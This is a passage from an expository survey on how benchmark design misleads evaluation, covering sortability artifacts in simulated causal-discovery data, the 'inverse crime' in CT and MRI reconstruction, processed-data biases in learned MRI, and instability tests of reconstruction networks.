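*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) tested iSCMs on denser graphs and found that R² tended to fall along the causal order, the reverse of the original pattern. Several other repairs had also left patterns that tracked the causal order. One, which splits each variable's variance equally between noise and the variable's causes, made R² fall as strongly as it had risen under the original recipe. Another, the "DAG Onion" method, made variance itself fall along the order.

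Herman and colleagues then asked which patterns a simulator ought to have. In the chain X → Y → Z with unit weights and unit-variance noise, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. A scientist who never measured X would draw the graph as Y → Z, but Y and Z would still have variances of 2 and 3. The number of ancestors a variable has in the graph depends partly on what the scientist chose to measure, so they conclude that a simulator shouldn't tie variance to it. By contrast, the share of a variable's variance that the graph explains can reasonably depend on how many of its direct causes the graph includes, since nothing in the graph explains Y when X is left out.

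Their own scheme, UUMC, builds on this. For a variable with d direct causes, it picks a point uniformly at random inside a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The point's coordinates become the weights, and the noise gets variance 1 − r², where r is the point's distance from the centre. The scheme then rescales the weights and noise so that the variable's total variance is 1, which corrects for correlations among the causes. Before that correction, noise makes up two thirds of the variance on average with one cause, and one third with four. Any ratio of weight to noise can occur, whereas the usual iSCM settings keep it between 0.5 and 2.

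Even UUMC data have a mildly reversed R² pattern, and Herman and colleagues argue that real data should too. A variable with many effects is easy to reconstruct, because each effect contains a noisy copy of it and the noise partly cancels. A variable with many causes has its own noise, which can't be predicted from those causes. Other things being equal, R² is therefore slightly higher for common causes, which come early in the causal order, than for common effects, which come late.

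The choice of simulator also changed how the algorithms compared. NOTEARS came first with the old recipe, and only BOSS, a method that searches over variable orders, came close. NOTEARS fell sharply under all the newer schemes. BOSS led under these, but its lead was smallest on UUMC data.

### Sorting by the shape of the graph

All these repairs change the weights and noise but not the random graphs. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed that the graphs themselves have a pattern.

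A variable's relatives are the variable itself, its ancestors, and everything that descends from any of them. In A → C ← B, the relatives of A are A and C, and the relatives of C are all three variables. An effect's relatives include all the relatives of its causes, so the number of relatives never falls along an arrow. Rel-sortability is the share of arrows along which this number rises, with ties counting one half. It is 1 in A → C ← B. In a simple chain, every variable has the same relatives, so rel-sortability is 0.5, the lowest possible value.

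A variable is normally correlated with its relatives and not with other variables, so a method can estimate how many relatives it has by counting the variables it correlates with. In Erdős–Rényi graphs of up to 100 variables, rel-sortability was high at between one and about five arrows per variable, a range that includes many published simulations. Sorting variables by the estimated number of relatives and then running regressions gave very good graphs at one or two arrows per variable. On moderately sparse graphs from iSCM, DAG Onion and UUMC simulators, this method matched or beat sorting by R².

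In the same experiments, Reisach and colleagues found high R²-sortability in iSCMs as the graphs grew denser, whereas Herman and colleagues had found the reverse. Reisach's group drew the weights from a narrower range, between 0.5 and 1, which may explain the disagreement. Nobody can call a simulator free of R²-sortability without saying which graphs and weights they used.

Rel-sortability varies widely across real graphs. It is 0.50 for the immune-cell protein network, between 0.68 and 0.90 for five stations of a manufacturing line, and 0.96 for the whole line. Simulations that always use high values therefore represent only some applications. Reisach and colleagues suggest building graphs from time series instead. A researcher draws a graph that may contain loops, copies every variable for each time step, and points each arrow from one step to the next. If each variable influences its own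 future, and influence between any two variables can travel either both ways or not at all, rel-sortability approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows.

### Two real systems with opposite patterns

Whether sortability is an artifact of simulation depends on whether real data have it too. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) measured it in two real datasets whose causal graphs are known. One records extreme river flow, where the direction of the water gives the graph. The other comes from the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices with light sources, fans and sensors, whose causal links are known because people built the devices.

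| System | Varsortability | R²-sortability |
|---|---|---|
| Danube | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Lower Colorado | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Middle Colorado | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Upper Colorado | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Causal Chambers, 17 datasets | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.46 |

Variance falls from cause to effect almost everywhere along the Danube, but it nearly always rises in the chambers. Lohse and Wahl hypothesize that a river's widening downstream may dampen extremes, while in the chambers disturbances such as turbulence may add more noise the further a variable is from the experimenter's controls. They conclude that discarding the scale of measurements may be premature.

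The R² column depends on how the measure is adapted to time series. Lohse and Wahl's version leaves out a variable's own past. Herman and colleagues, who include Wahl, prefer to include it, and show that doing so can reverse the relation between the two kinds of sortability. They also interpret the same results differently, as a sign that the consistent pattern in simulated data is unrealistic.

The two readings are compatible, because variance can be very informative about a particular system and still mislead someone who doesn't know whether it rises or falls along the causal order. Sorting the Danube stations by increasing variance would give almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Even sorting them by decreasing variance and then running regressions scored only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect graph, compared with 0.11 for a random order and 0.56 for PCMCI+, a version of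 PC for time series. On one of the two chamber datasets on which the algorithms were run, sorting by increasing variance scored 0.37 and PCMCI+ only 0.08.

### Sortability as a stated assumption

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, question whether sortability should count as a flaw. (Weichwald co-authored all three papers that introduced the sortability measures.) Every method needs assumptions that data can't fully test. Researchers accept non-Gaussian noise or equal noise variances as assumptions and publish theorems about them, but treat high varsortability as something to remove. If varsortability is 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, which is just as good a theorem. Kugler and colleagues find no stated principle for treating these assumptions differently.

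Their experiments show how much a benchmark's design can affect its results. They compared DirectLiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of every arrow, with FLOP, which uses only covariances and returns an equivalence class of graphs. They drew one graph at random from that class as FLOP's answer. The data came from linear models with 50 variables, 1,000 rows and non-Gaussian noise, so DirectLiNGAM's assumption held.

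On Erdős–Rényi graphs with four direct causes per variable on average, FLOP still came closer to the true graph. These graphs have very small equivalence classes, so FLOP had to guess the direction of only a few arrows. (A graph with a rel-sortability of 1 is always alone in its class.) On chains in which no variable has two causes, each class contains 50 graphs. There FLOP found which variables were linked but had to guess the directions, and DirectLiNGAM came closer to the true graph.

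Kugler and colleagues then varied one condition at a time:

- As graphs became denser, FLOP got worse quickly while DirectLiNGAM held up. At 16 causes per variable, FLOP often found graphs that scored at least as well as the true one but were wrong, so a better search would not have helped.
- As the noise approached a Gaussian distribution, DirectLiNGAM failed and FLOP was unaffected.
- On chains with larger weights, sorting by variance improved and the other two methods stayed about the same.

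The best method also depended on the measure of success. In one setting with uniform noise, FLOP did best on structural Hamming distance, while DirectLiNGAM did best on a measure that gives more weight to the causal order. Repairs also create new problems. iSCMs tend to have smaller effective weights than the original models, which makes some real links harder to detect, and FLOP did slightly worse on them. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that no benchmark can avoid such effects, because any restriction on the models favours some methods. They want benchmark designers to state their choices as assumptions and report where each method begins to fail.

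That is a good rule for reporting results, but some assumptions are still more usable than others. An engineer often knows in which order a production line took its measurements, but few people know in advance whether variance rises or falls along a causal order they haven't yet found, and the Danube and chamber results suggest that guessing is risky. Kugler and colleagues accept that theory and benchmark design alone can't settle the matter, which depends on the application.

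### Turning down genes in living cells

Researchers can avoid simulated graphs by intervening on a real system and seeing what changes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two large experiments that did this to human cells. The experimenters used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn down one gene in each treated cell, then measured the activity of many genes in that cell. After quality checks, one dataset has 162,751 cells from a leukaemia cell line, with 622 genes targeted, and the other has 162,733 cells from a retinal cell line, with 383 genes targeted. Each dataset includes about 11,000 control cells in which no gene was turned down.

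Nobody knows the true gene network, so CausalBench scores predictions against the effects of interventions in cells held back from training. The first of its two main measures takes each predicted arrow from gene A to gene B and compares B's activity in cells where A was turned down with B's activity in control cells. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to be shifted to match the other, and averages this over all predicted arrows. A higher average means the method picked out stronger effects.

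A method could score well on that measure by predicting only a few obvious arrows, so the second measure checks for missed effects. It samples pairs of genes where the method predicted no path from the first to the second, and tests whether turning down the first changes the second. The false omission rate is the share of these pairs with a significant change. Because the test uses a 5 percent significance threshold, even a method that missed nothing would score about 5 percent.

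Chevalley and colleagues gave some methods data from only the control cells and others the intervention data as well. In theory, the methods with intervention data should have a large advantage, because interventions can determine arrow directions that observation can't. They do have that advantage on synthetic benchmarks, but they did no better overall on the real cells. In the clearest comparison, GIES, which extends greedy equivalence search (GES) to use interventions, ranked below GES on both datasets.

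Causal methods as a group didn't beat non-causal ones either. GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from the others with decision trees, ranked first on the leukaemia cells and second on the retinal cells. It found many more interactions than most methods, but with low precision. Sortnregress ranked third on the leukaemia cells and first on the retinal cells. DCDI-G, the best method that used interventions, ranked second and third.

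One reason is that most of the methods, including GES, GIES and DCDI-G, needed too much computing power to handle all the genes at once, so the benchmark ran them on small groups of genes and joined the results. This hides causes outside each group, and many of these methods assume that no causes are hidden. Gene networks also contain feedback loops, which most of the methods rule out. The result is therefore strong evidence that success on synthetic data didn't carry over to these cells, but much weaker evidence about the value of interventions in principle.

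Sortnregress's high rank is harder to interpret. Chevalley and colleagues take it as a sign that variance in these data holds causal information that most methods fail to use. The scoring may also favour sortnregress, which places genes that vary a lot late in the order. The Wasserstein distance is measured in units of gene activity, so it can be larger for those genes. Neither measure distinguishes a direct effect from one that passes through other genes.

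In 2023 the organisers opened the task to outside teams. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entries improved significantly on earlier methods, especially in handling large networks and using the intervention data. One of the best entries, BetterBoost, made a simple change to GRNBoost. For each pair of genes, it tested whether turning down the first changed the distribution of the second's expression. It then ranked the pairs by the strength of the evidence and used GRNBoost's score to break ties.

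This shows that the intervention data held useful information that the earlier methods had missed. But BetterBoost's test is very close to what the benchmark measures. The held-back cells had the same genes turned down as the training cells, so a method could do well by listing the pairs that had already responded, whether or not one gene acts directly on the other. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't tell whether an effect is direct. A better score in the challenge is therefore good evidence that a method finds real effects of interventions, but weaker evidence that it recovers the network.

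### Methods trained on simulated data

Some recent methods learn causal discovery from large collections of simulated datasets, then predict the graph behind a new dataset directly. These methods can learn to rely on a simulator's artifacts. Ormaniec and colleagues tested an early example, AVICI, which was trained on ordinary standardised data. It did worse on iSCM data, as one would expect if it had learned to use the rising correlations.

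*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed with such methods in mind. It contains 1,200 causal models, of which 1,000 are synthetic, with varied graphs and mechanisms. Another 100 describe everyday operational processes whose variables and arrows a person can check, and the last 100 take their mechanisms from scientific equations. The benchmark also includes public real datasets with published graphs as an additional check. Any fixed benchmark can end up in the training data of later methods, so Li and colleagues released only half of the models at first. They use the other half for a leaderboard, are releasing it gradually, and plan to add new models.

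The best and second-best methods often changed from one family of models to the next, and methods that did well on the synthetic models didn't reliably do well on the other two families or on the real data. A pretrained method may also score high in one family only because its training data came from a similar simulator.

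## Image reconstruction tested on data from its own model: the inverse crime

In causal discovery, methods did well on simulated data by exploiting patterns that the simulators had left behind. Tests of image reconstruction can mislead more directly. The software that turns a scanner's measurements into an image contains a mathematical model of the scanner, and developers can use the same model to make their test data, which researchers call the inverse crime. A method can then get a perfect score even if its model of the scanner is badly wrong.

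### From measurements back to an image

A CT scanner records how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body along many different lines. The radio signals in MRI give the strength of each spatial frequency in the image, meaning each pattern of fine or coarse ripples. In both cases the usual description is

y = A x + noise,

where x is the list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and A is the forward model, the mathematical description of how an object produces the measurements. Reconstruction has to work backwards from y to x, which makes it an inverse problem.

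Many inverse problems are ill-conditioned, meaning small errors in y can cause large errors in x. This happens when some features of the object barely affect the measurements. If a feature reaches the detector at one hundredth of its strength, the method has to multiply that part of the data by 100 to recover it, and any error there grows by the same factor. Methods limit this error with regularisation, which means searching for an image that fits the measurements while penalising implausible ones. Tikhonov regularisation penalises large pixel values. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses speckle but still allows some sharp edges.

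To test a method, developers need an object whose contents they know, called a phantom. A phantom can be physical, often made of materials that imitate tissue, or numerical, existing only in a computer. The best-known numerical phantom, which Shepp and Logan published in 1974, represents a slice through a head as a set of ellipses. With a numerical phantom, the developer knows x exactly but has no measurements, and so must also choose a forward model to produce y.

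### Why the test can't fail

The mathematicians Colton and Kress coined the term "inverse crime" in a textbook on scattering problems. They wanted the program that generates the simulated data to have "no connection" with the program that inverts them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines the crime as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to generate and invert the data.

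Suppose there is no noise and A can be inverted. The developer computes y = A x, and the method then computes A⁻¹y = A⁻¹A x = x. This calculation doesn't involve the real scanner, so the method recovers x exactly whether or not A resembles the scanner.

For example, take an object with two components, both equal to 1. The method models the scanner as A = diag(1, 0.01), so the first component reaches the detector at full strength and the second at one hundredth. The real scanner's matrix is diag(1, 0.015). Data simulated from the method's own model are 1 and 0.01, and dividing them by 1 and 0.01 recovers the object exactly. The real scanner measures 1 and 0.015, and the same division gives 1 and 1.5. The second component is 50 percent too large, although the measurement differed from the model's prediction by only 0.005. If the method had used diag(1, 0.5), the test on data from its own model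 would still have shown no error, but on the real scanner the second component would have come out as 0.03.

Tuning on such data also goes wrong. With Tikhonov regularisation, the method multiplies the second measurement by 0.01/(0.0001 + λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the self-made data, the best λ is zero. On the real scanner, λ = 0.00005 would have given almost exactly the right answer. But if the scanner's second entry had been 0.005, the method would have returned 0.5 without a penalty, and any penalty would have increased the error. The developer can't tell from the self-made data which of these cases applies.

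The textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* demonstrates the problem on a blurred signal sampled at 64 points. Inverting the matrix that produced the blur seems to recover the signal perfectly, but with 1 percent noise the same inversion is useless. The apparently perfect recovery disappears even without added noise when the data are made separately, with a blur whose half-width is 0.041 instead of 0.04, computed at 1,000 points and interpolated to the 64, because the inversion amplifies these slight differences.

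### The size of the bias in MRI

In *Realistic Analytical Phantoms for Parallel Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Guerquin-Kern, Lejeune and colleagues (2012) measured how much the inverse crime inflates a method's apparent performance in a plausible scan. In parallel MRI, several receiver coils record at once, so the scanner can take fewer measurements. The researchers simulated a scan with eight coils and a quarter of the usual measurements.

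Their phantom was a slice through a brain, made of regions of constant brightness with smoothly curved outlines. They derived formulas for the measurements that these continuous shapes would produce, which avoided converting the phantom to pixels. For comparison, they also used the common shortcut of rasterising the phantom (converting it to pixels) and computing the measurements from the pixels. They deliberately committed the inverse crime by using the same 256 × 256 pixel grid for this as for the reconstruction. They added the same noise to both datasets and tuned the regularisation for the best score each time.

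The table gives their results for echo-planar imaging, one of two scanning patterns. It uses the values printed in *Simulation*, a thesis chapter adapted from the paper, with the analytical scores obtained by subtracting the reported bias. The score is the signal-to-error ratio in decibels, so higher is better, and an increase of 20 dB means the error is ten times smaller.

| Signal-to-noise ratio of the data | Tikhonov, rasterised | Tikhonov, analytical | Total variation, rasterised | Total variation, analytical |
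|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB (very little noise) | 36.25 | 20.23 | 42.25 | 20.40 |
| 30 dB (normal) | 26.30 | 19.35 | 32.75 | 20.18 |
| 20 dB (very noisy) | 16.73 | 15.12 | 23.92 | 18.90 |

With the least noise, the inverse crime improved total variation's score by 21.85 dB, which made the error look about 12 times smaller than it was. The bias was smaller with more noise, because noise then caused more of the error. With the spiral scanning pattern, the bias ranged from 0.75 to 13.45 dB.

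Total variation beat Tikhonov in every condition on both kinds of data, but the size of its lead depended on which kind was used. At the normal noise level, it led by 6.45 dB on rasterised data and by only 0.83 dB on analytical data, which matters to anyone deciding whether the more complicated method is worth the trouble. The rasterised data also greatly exaggerated the benefit of a cleaner signal. Going from 30 to 40 dB seemed to improve total variation by 9.5 dB on rasterised data, but the gain on analytical data was about 0.2 dB.

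The bias comes from sharp edges. An edge contains arbitrarily high spatial frequencies, but a scanner measures them only up to a limit. An image computed directly from those measurements has ripples beside each edge, known as Gibbs ringing. Rasterising the phantom first mixes the frequencies above the limit into the lower ones, an effect called aliasing. The simulated measurements are then exactly what a grid of pixels would produce, so reversing the calculation on a full set of them returns the pixels without ringing. A real scanner measures a continuous body, so the ringing appears. Guerquin-Kern and colleagues remark that it is counterintuitive for aliasing to make an image look better.

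The analytical data are still simulated, with Gaussian noise and a phantom whose flat regions suit total variation. The figures therefore measure only the bias from using the same pixels to simulate the data and reconstruct the image, not any error in the model of the scanner's physics.

### What self-made data are good for

Wirgin argued against banning such tests completely. In one of his examples, a wave reflects off a flat mirror and the method has to find the mirror's position from the reflection. Even when the same model generates the data and interprets it, infinitely many positions, spaced half a wavelength apart, produce the same reflection. The test thus reveals an ambiguity in the measurement itself. It also suggests a remedy, since changing the wavelength moves the false positions but not the true one.

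Wirgin also calculated that when a quadratic model generates the data and a linear one inverts them, the relative error grows with the size of the neglected quadratic term. He took this as a reason not to mismatch the models deliberately. But a real scanner differs from its model anyway, so a test ought to reveal this error.

A more practical defence is that self-made data help find mistakes in code. Sidky and Pan (2026), in *Notes on the primal-dual algorithm for convex optimization*, deliberately used noiseless data of this kind to study algorithms for breast CT. An exact fit to the data must exist, so a correct program should be able to reduce the mismatch to zero. They also tested how quickly an algorithm converges and whether a scan takes enough measurements to determine the image. If it does, the final image matches the phantom.

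Electrical impedance tomography (EIT) maps conductivity inside the body from currents and voltages at the skin. Lionheart's review, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, likewise treats a noiseless test on the method's own model as a natural first step. The test can reveal a fault in the program, but passing it is no evidence that the forward model matches the scanner, so Lionheart wants developers to run harder tests before they publish.

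### Precautions and what they leave untested

The usual precaution is to simulate on a finer grid than the one used for reconstruction. *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset* (2019), a public CT benchmark, does this because a method might otherwise do well only because it suits one grid. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) simulates at a resolution of 256 and reconstructs at 128. In the MRI experiment, doubling the phantom's resolution to 512 × 512 pixels cut the bias to less than 0.6 dB. Lionheart adds that the finer mesh shouldn't simply subdivide the coarse one.

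Simulating the data on a finer grid than the one used for reconstruction can still be a mild test. In *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, Abo Oraig (2026) simulated CT scans of small images on a grid five times finer than the reconstruction grid. With 20 viewing angles, the resulting mismatch was only 6 percent of the size of the noise, and Abo Oraig notes that the finer grid reduces the inverse crime without removing it. The test also can't detect mistakes about the X-ray beam, the detector or the patient's movement that the simulation and the reconstruction share.

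Developers can also change the numerical solver. *Stochastic Reconstruction of the Speed of Sound in Breast Ultrasound Computed Tomography* (2025) made its data with one solver, using 0.2 mm pixels, and inverted them with another, using 0.32 mm pixels, but the physical model was the same. A large change in the data also doesn't guarantee a hard test. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trained a method on waves simulated with one numerical scheme and tested it on waves from cruder schemes. The data differed by up to 10 percent, but the adjoints, which are rough images computed directly from the data, were almost unchanged.

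A stronger check is to simulate the data with different physics from the reconstruction. In impedance tomography, current spreads through the whole body, but many researchers reconstructed a slice as if the body were two-dimensional. Simulating in three dimensions and reconstructing in two would expose the resulting errors in the position and shape of objects, but not errors caused by something missing from both models.

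The calculation can also include the model's own error. The University of Eastern Finland's *Bayesian Approximation Error Approach* treats the mismatch as an extra random term added to the measurements, and estimates its average and spread. *Iterative Updating of Model Error for Bayesian Inversion* (2017) lists common causes of mismatch, such as replacing a slow model with a simpler one or fixing a poorly known quantity at a single value. In the two-component example, a developer who thought the second entry might lie between 0.005 and 0.015 could test that whole range and find errors of up to 50 percent. If the real value were 0.03, outside the tested range, the test would not reveal that the error was 200 percent.

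Simulated noise needs similar care. Lionheart observes that mathematicians tend to add independent Gaussian noise of equal size to every measurement, but in patients, movement and changing contact between electrodes and skin produce errors that are correlated across measurements. The phrase "5% random noise" is also ambiguous, because 5% of the largest voltage could be much larger than the smallest voltages. He also warns against using knowledge of the correct image to tune a program's settings, and recommends blind trials on both simulated and experimental data.

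Only measured data include effects that nobody thought to model, and they can reveal differences between methods that look alike in simulation. *Physical Fidelity of Wave-Based Inverse Problems under Broken Time-Reversal Symmetry* (2026) compared three reconstructions in holography. The three looked similar when the same model generated and inverted the data, but they differed on experimental data. But measured data rarely come with a known answer, and data in public MRI databases may have gone through hidden processing.

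### Digital copies of real phantoms

Gröhl, Kunyansky and colleagues (2025), in *Digital twins enable full-reference quality assessment of photoacoustic image reconstructions*, tried to combine real measurements with a known answer. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser pulse warms tissue slightly, the tissue expands, and detectors around it record the resulting sound wave. The reconstruction method has to recover the initial pressure at each point. This pressure is unknown even in a carefully made physical phantom, because it depends on how the scanner's light spreads through the object.

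They made 30 cylindrical phantoms, measured how samples of each material absorb and scatter light, and built numerical copies of each phantom and the scanner. They simulated the light in these "digital twins" to get a reference image of the initial pressure, and simulated the sound to predict measurements that they could compare with the real ones.

They used 15 of the phantoms to calibrate the simulation, adjusting its scale and adding both the scanner's known response and noise recorded in an empty water bath. Compared with rescaling alone, this raised the correlation between simulated and real signals from 0.75 to 0.81 and cut the typical error from 2.75 to 2.27 (arbitrary units). These figures measure the gap between simulation and experiment, which a purely simulated test can't do.

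They then ran six reconstruction algorithms on the real measurements and scored the results against the reference images. The table shows three of their six measures. Higher is better for the first two, and a smaller edge width means a sharper image.

| Algorithm | Correlation with reference | Perceptual similarity (HaarPSI) | Edge width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative time reversal | 0.77 | 0.31 | 4.92 |
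| Time reversal | 0.76 | 0.37 | 4.79 |
| Fourier-based | 0.61 | 0.32 | 4.55 |
| Model-based | 0.57 | 0.46 | 6.42 |
| Filtered backprojection | 0.57 | 0.50 | 7.35 |
| Delay-and-sum | 0.24 | 0.33 | 8.20 |

The two time-reversal methods did best on most measures, but filtered backprojection did best on perceptual similarity and the Fourier-based method gave the sharpest edges. Even with a known reference, the best algorithm depended on the measure, and Gröhl and colleagues suggest choosing measures to suit the intended use.

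The reference is a simulation, so an error in the twin can lower the score of an accurate algorithm. The reference also depends partly on one of the algorithms, because the team outlined each material by hand on images that delay-and-sum had produced from the scanner's data. This doesn't seem to have helped delay-and-sum much, since it came last on four of the six measures. The calibration missed some systematic, non-linear differences between simulation and experiment. The phantoms consist of a few uniform materials, and imitating the variety of living tissue would require more elaborate fabrication, such as 3D printing.

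## Learned MRI reconstruction: curated data, raw data and patients

Scans of real patients don't necessarily avoid the inverse crime, even though they come from a scanner and not from the developer's own model. Most public MRI databases contain finished images, while a reconstruction method needs the scanner's measurements. Researchers have often computed "measurements" from such images, and the earlier processing of the images then made the methods look better than they were. Testing on raw measurements removes that problem, but some networks tested this way have added blood vessels that the patient didn't have, and a good score doesn't show whether a radiologist would miss a tumour.

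### k-space and the missing measurements

An MRI scanner takes one measurement for each spatial frequency and stores the measurements in a table called k-space. Measurements near the centre of the table capture coarse features of the image, and those near the edge capture fine detail. If the table is full, an inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image.

The hardware limits how fast the scanner can record the lines of this table, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer of them, which is called undersampling. An acceleration factor of R = 4 means recording a quarter of the table. Long scans are uncomfortable and give patients more time to move, which blurs the image, as Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*.

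When entries are missing, many images fit the measurements equally well. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 7 and 3, and the scanner records only their sum, 10. The images (5, 5) and (3, 7) would fit just as well. To choose among them, a method needs a prior, an assumption about what such images usually look like. Compressed sensing, the leading classical approach, assumes that a suitable mathematical transform would turn most of the image's numbers into zeros or near-zeros. A neural network learns its prior from earlier scans. Oscanoa, Middione and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, report that conventional methods reached two- to threefold undersampling for two-dimensional heart scans, and that networks went further because they learned a prior for the particular application.

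To train a network, developers usually compute a reference image from full k-space data. They then delete part of the data and adjust the network's weights until its output comes close to the reference. They test the network in the same way on other scans. Deleting data like this is called retrospective undersampling, because the scanner recorded everything and the developers simulated the faster scan afterwards.

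Some of the best networks alternate between fitting the measurements and cleaning up the image. One step of such a network is

x_new = x − η Aᴴ(A x − y) + CNN(x),

where y and A are again the measurements and the forward model, x is the current image, Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A and η is a step size. The middle term pulls the image towards agreement with the scanner. The last term is a neural network that removes noise and artifacts. In the two-pixel example, the middle term is zero for both (7, 3) and (3, 7), so only the network can choose between them.

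### Measurements made from finished images

Few databases contain raw k-space data, and many more contain images collected for other purposes, such as measuring organs. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when researchers apply a Fourier transform to such images and treat the result as raw data.

Many commercial scanners enlarge an image by zero-padding, which means surrounding the measured k-space with zeros before computing the image. They then combine the images from the receiver coils into one image of non-negative brightness values. This step is non-linear, so a Fourier transform of the final image gives a k-space with non-zero values where the zeros were. This larger k-space looks fully sampled, although only its centre comes from measurements.

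Next, the researcher undersamples this table. Common sampling patterns record the centre more densely than the edges, and zero-padding leaves all the real data in the centre. With 2x padding, the real data occupy the central quarter of the table. Shimron and colleagues sampled 17 percent of the whole table, a nominal sixfold acceleration. A pattern weighted mildly towards the centre captured 24 percent of the real data, and a strongly weighted one captured 38 percent. The effective accelerations were therefore 4.1-fold and 2.6-fold, though a paper would still report sixfold.

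To measure the effect on scores, they processed raw knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection that includes k-space data, in controlled ways. They tested compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which represents small patches of the image with a few learned patterns) and a neural network called MoDL. They tuned, trained and tested each method separately on every version of the data, as someone who had downloaded only that version would do. The table gives the average normalised root-mean-square error at a nominal fourfold acceleration, so lower is better.

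| Method and preference for the centre | No padding | 2x padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, weak | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% |
| Compressed sensing, strong | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% |
| Dictionary learning, weak | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% |
| Dictionary learning, strong | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% |
| Neural network, weak | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% |
| Neural network, strong | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% |

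Padding thus cut the error by 26 to 42 percent without any improvement in the methods. It also favoured the neural network over compressed sensing when sampling weakly favoured the centre of k-space. The two tied on unpadded data, but on padded data the network's error was 17 percent lower than that of compressed sensing.

The second kind of processing was JPEG compression, which saves storage by discarding some of an image's detail. Compressed sensing relies on images being simple in a mathematical sense, and a compressed image is simpler than the original. A network can also learn this simplicity from its training data. Here are the errors without compression and with heavy compression (a JPEG quality factor of 20; the usual default is 75).

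| Method | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 0.0091 to 0.0030 (−67%) | 0.0127 to 0.0065 (−48%) | 0.0149 to 0.0091 (−39%) |
| Dictionary learning | 0.0114 to 0.0073 (−36%) | 0.0155 to 0.0117 (−25%) | 0.0195 to 0.0166 (−15%) |
| Neural network | 0.0064 to 0.0036 (−44%) | 0.0095 to 0.0058 (−39%) | 0.0111 to 0.0071 (−36%) |

The paper's abstract lists an artificial improvement of up to 48 percent, which matches the result for compressed sensing at R = 3. The largest value in the paper's results is 67 percent, for the same method at R = 2. Also at R = 2, the neural network had the lowest error on uncompressed data, but compressed sensing had the lowest error on compressed data.

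In one example at R = 4, even the lighter default JPEG compression lowered the network's error by 30 percent, although the reconstructions with and without compression looked alike.

### Why the score improves as the image gets worse

Heavy compression visibly degrades an image but lowers the measured error, because the reference image and the simulated measurements come from the same compressed file. If compression has removed a fine line from an image of a knee, the line is missing from both, and a reconstruction isn't penalized for omitting it. A fair score would compare the reconstruction with the original unprocessed image, but the database doesn't have it.

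This also means that nobody can discover the problem by examining the scores more closely. Shimron and colleagues could detect it only because they had the raw data and had processed it themselves.

They then tested what would happen if a hospital used a network trained on processed data. Networks trained on 2x-padded data performed 47 percent worse on unpadded versions of the test scans than on padded versions of the same scans. Images of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, were blurrier, and some fine details were barely visible. Networks trained on JPEG images also did worse on uncompressed data.

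These experiments used single-coil data that the team derived from brightness images, and the main statistics come from 122 test slices from seven people. The experiments establish the mechanism well, but the exact percentages may not apply to modern multi-coil scans, and the experiments can't show how many published results are inflated. Shimron and colleagues say they increasingly noticed the practice while reviewing papers, but they didn't count cases. Their other evidence is that 73.3 percent of websites contain JPEG files, but we can infer little from that about medical databases.

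The tables show that processed data can help some methods more than others. The common defence that such data are good enough for comparing methods, because every method gets the same help, therefore doesn't always hold. Shimron and colleagues add that readers compare acceleration factors across papers. If one paper claims tenfold acceleration on padded data when the effective factor was only twofold, a careful group working with raw data may struggle to publish an honest result that looks worse.

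They recommend that database owners document every processing step. Researchers who have only processed images should check k-space for signs of padding and crop out any they find, report what they know about the processing, and try to estimate the bias by simulation. Cropping doesn't restore phase, which most databases discard, keeping only brightness. Without phase, k-space is symmetric, so about half of it is enough to recover the whole image.

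### Small disturbances and inserted symbols

A different worry is that a network can score well on suitable data but perform badly when that data changes slightly. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, in three ways.

First, for a given image and network, they used a program to search for the smallest disturbance that would alter the reconstruction the most. Some disturbances that were nearly invisible in the original image produced severe artifacts in the reconstruction. With a network called Deep MRI, even a disturbance too small to see produced an artifact that a doctor could have mistaken for anatomy. With another network, AUTOMAP, a small heart symbol they had added to a brain image gradually disappeared as the disturbance grew.

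Second, they added clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to check whether the networks would preserve them. A CT network trained only on images of ellipses lost all the details, which is not very surprising. DAGAN, an MRI network, blurred them substantially. Deep MRI preserved them well, although its training images contained no such symbols. The same network could therefore be very unstable in one test and very stable in another.

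Third, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to help. The two CT networks and DAGAN got worse, one network stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved as expected. (AUTOMAP can't accept a different number of measurements.)

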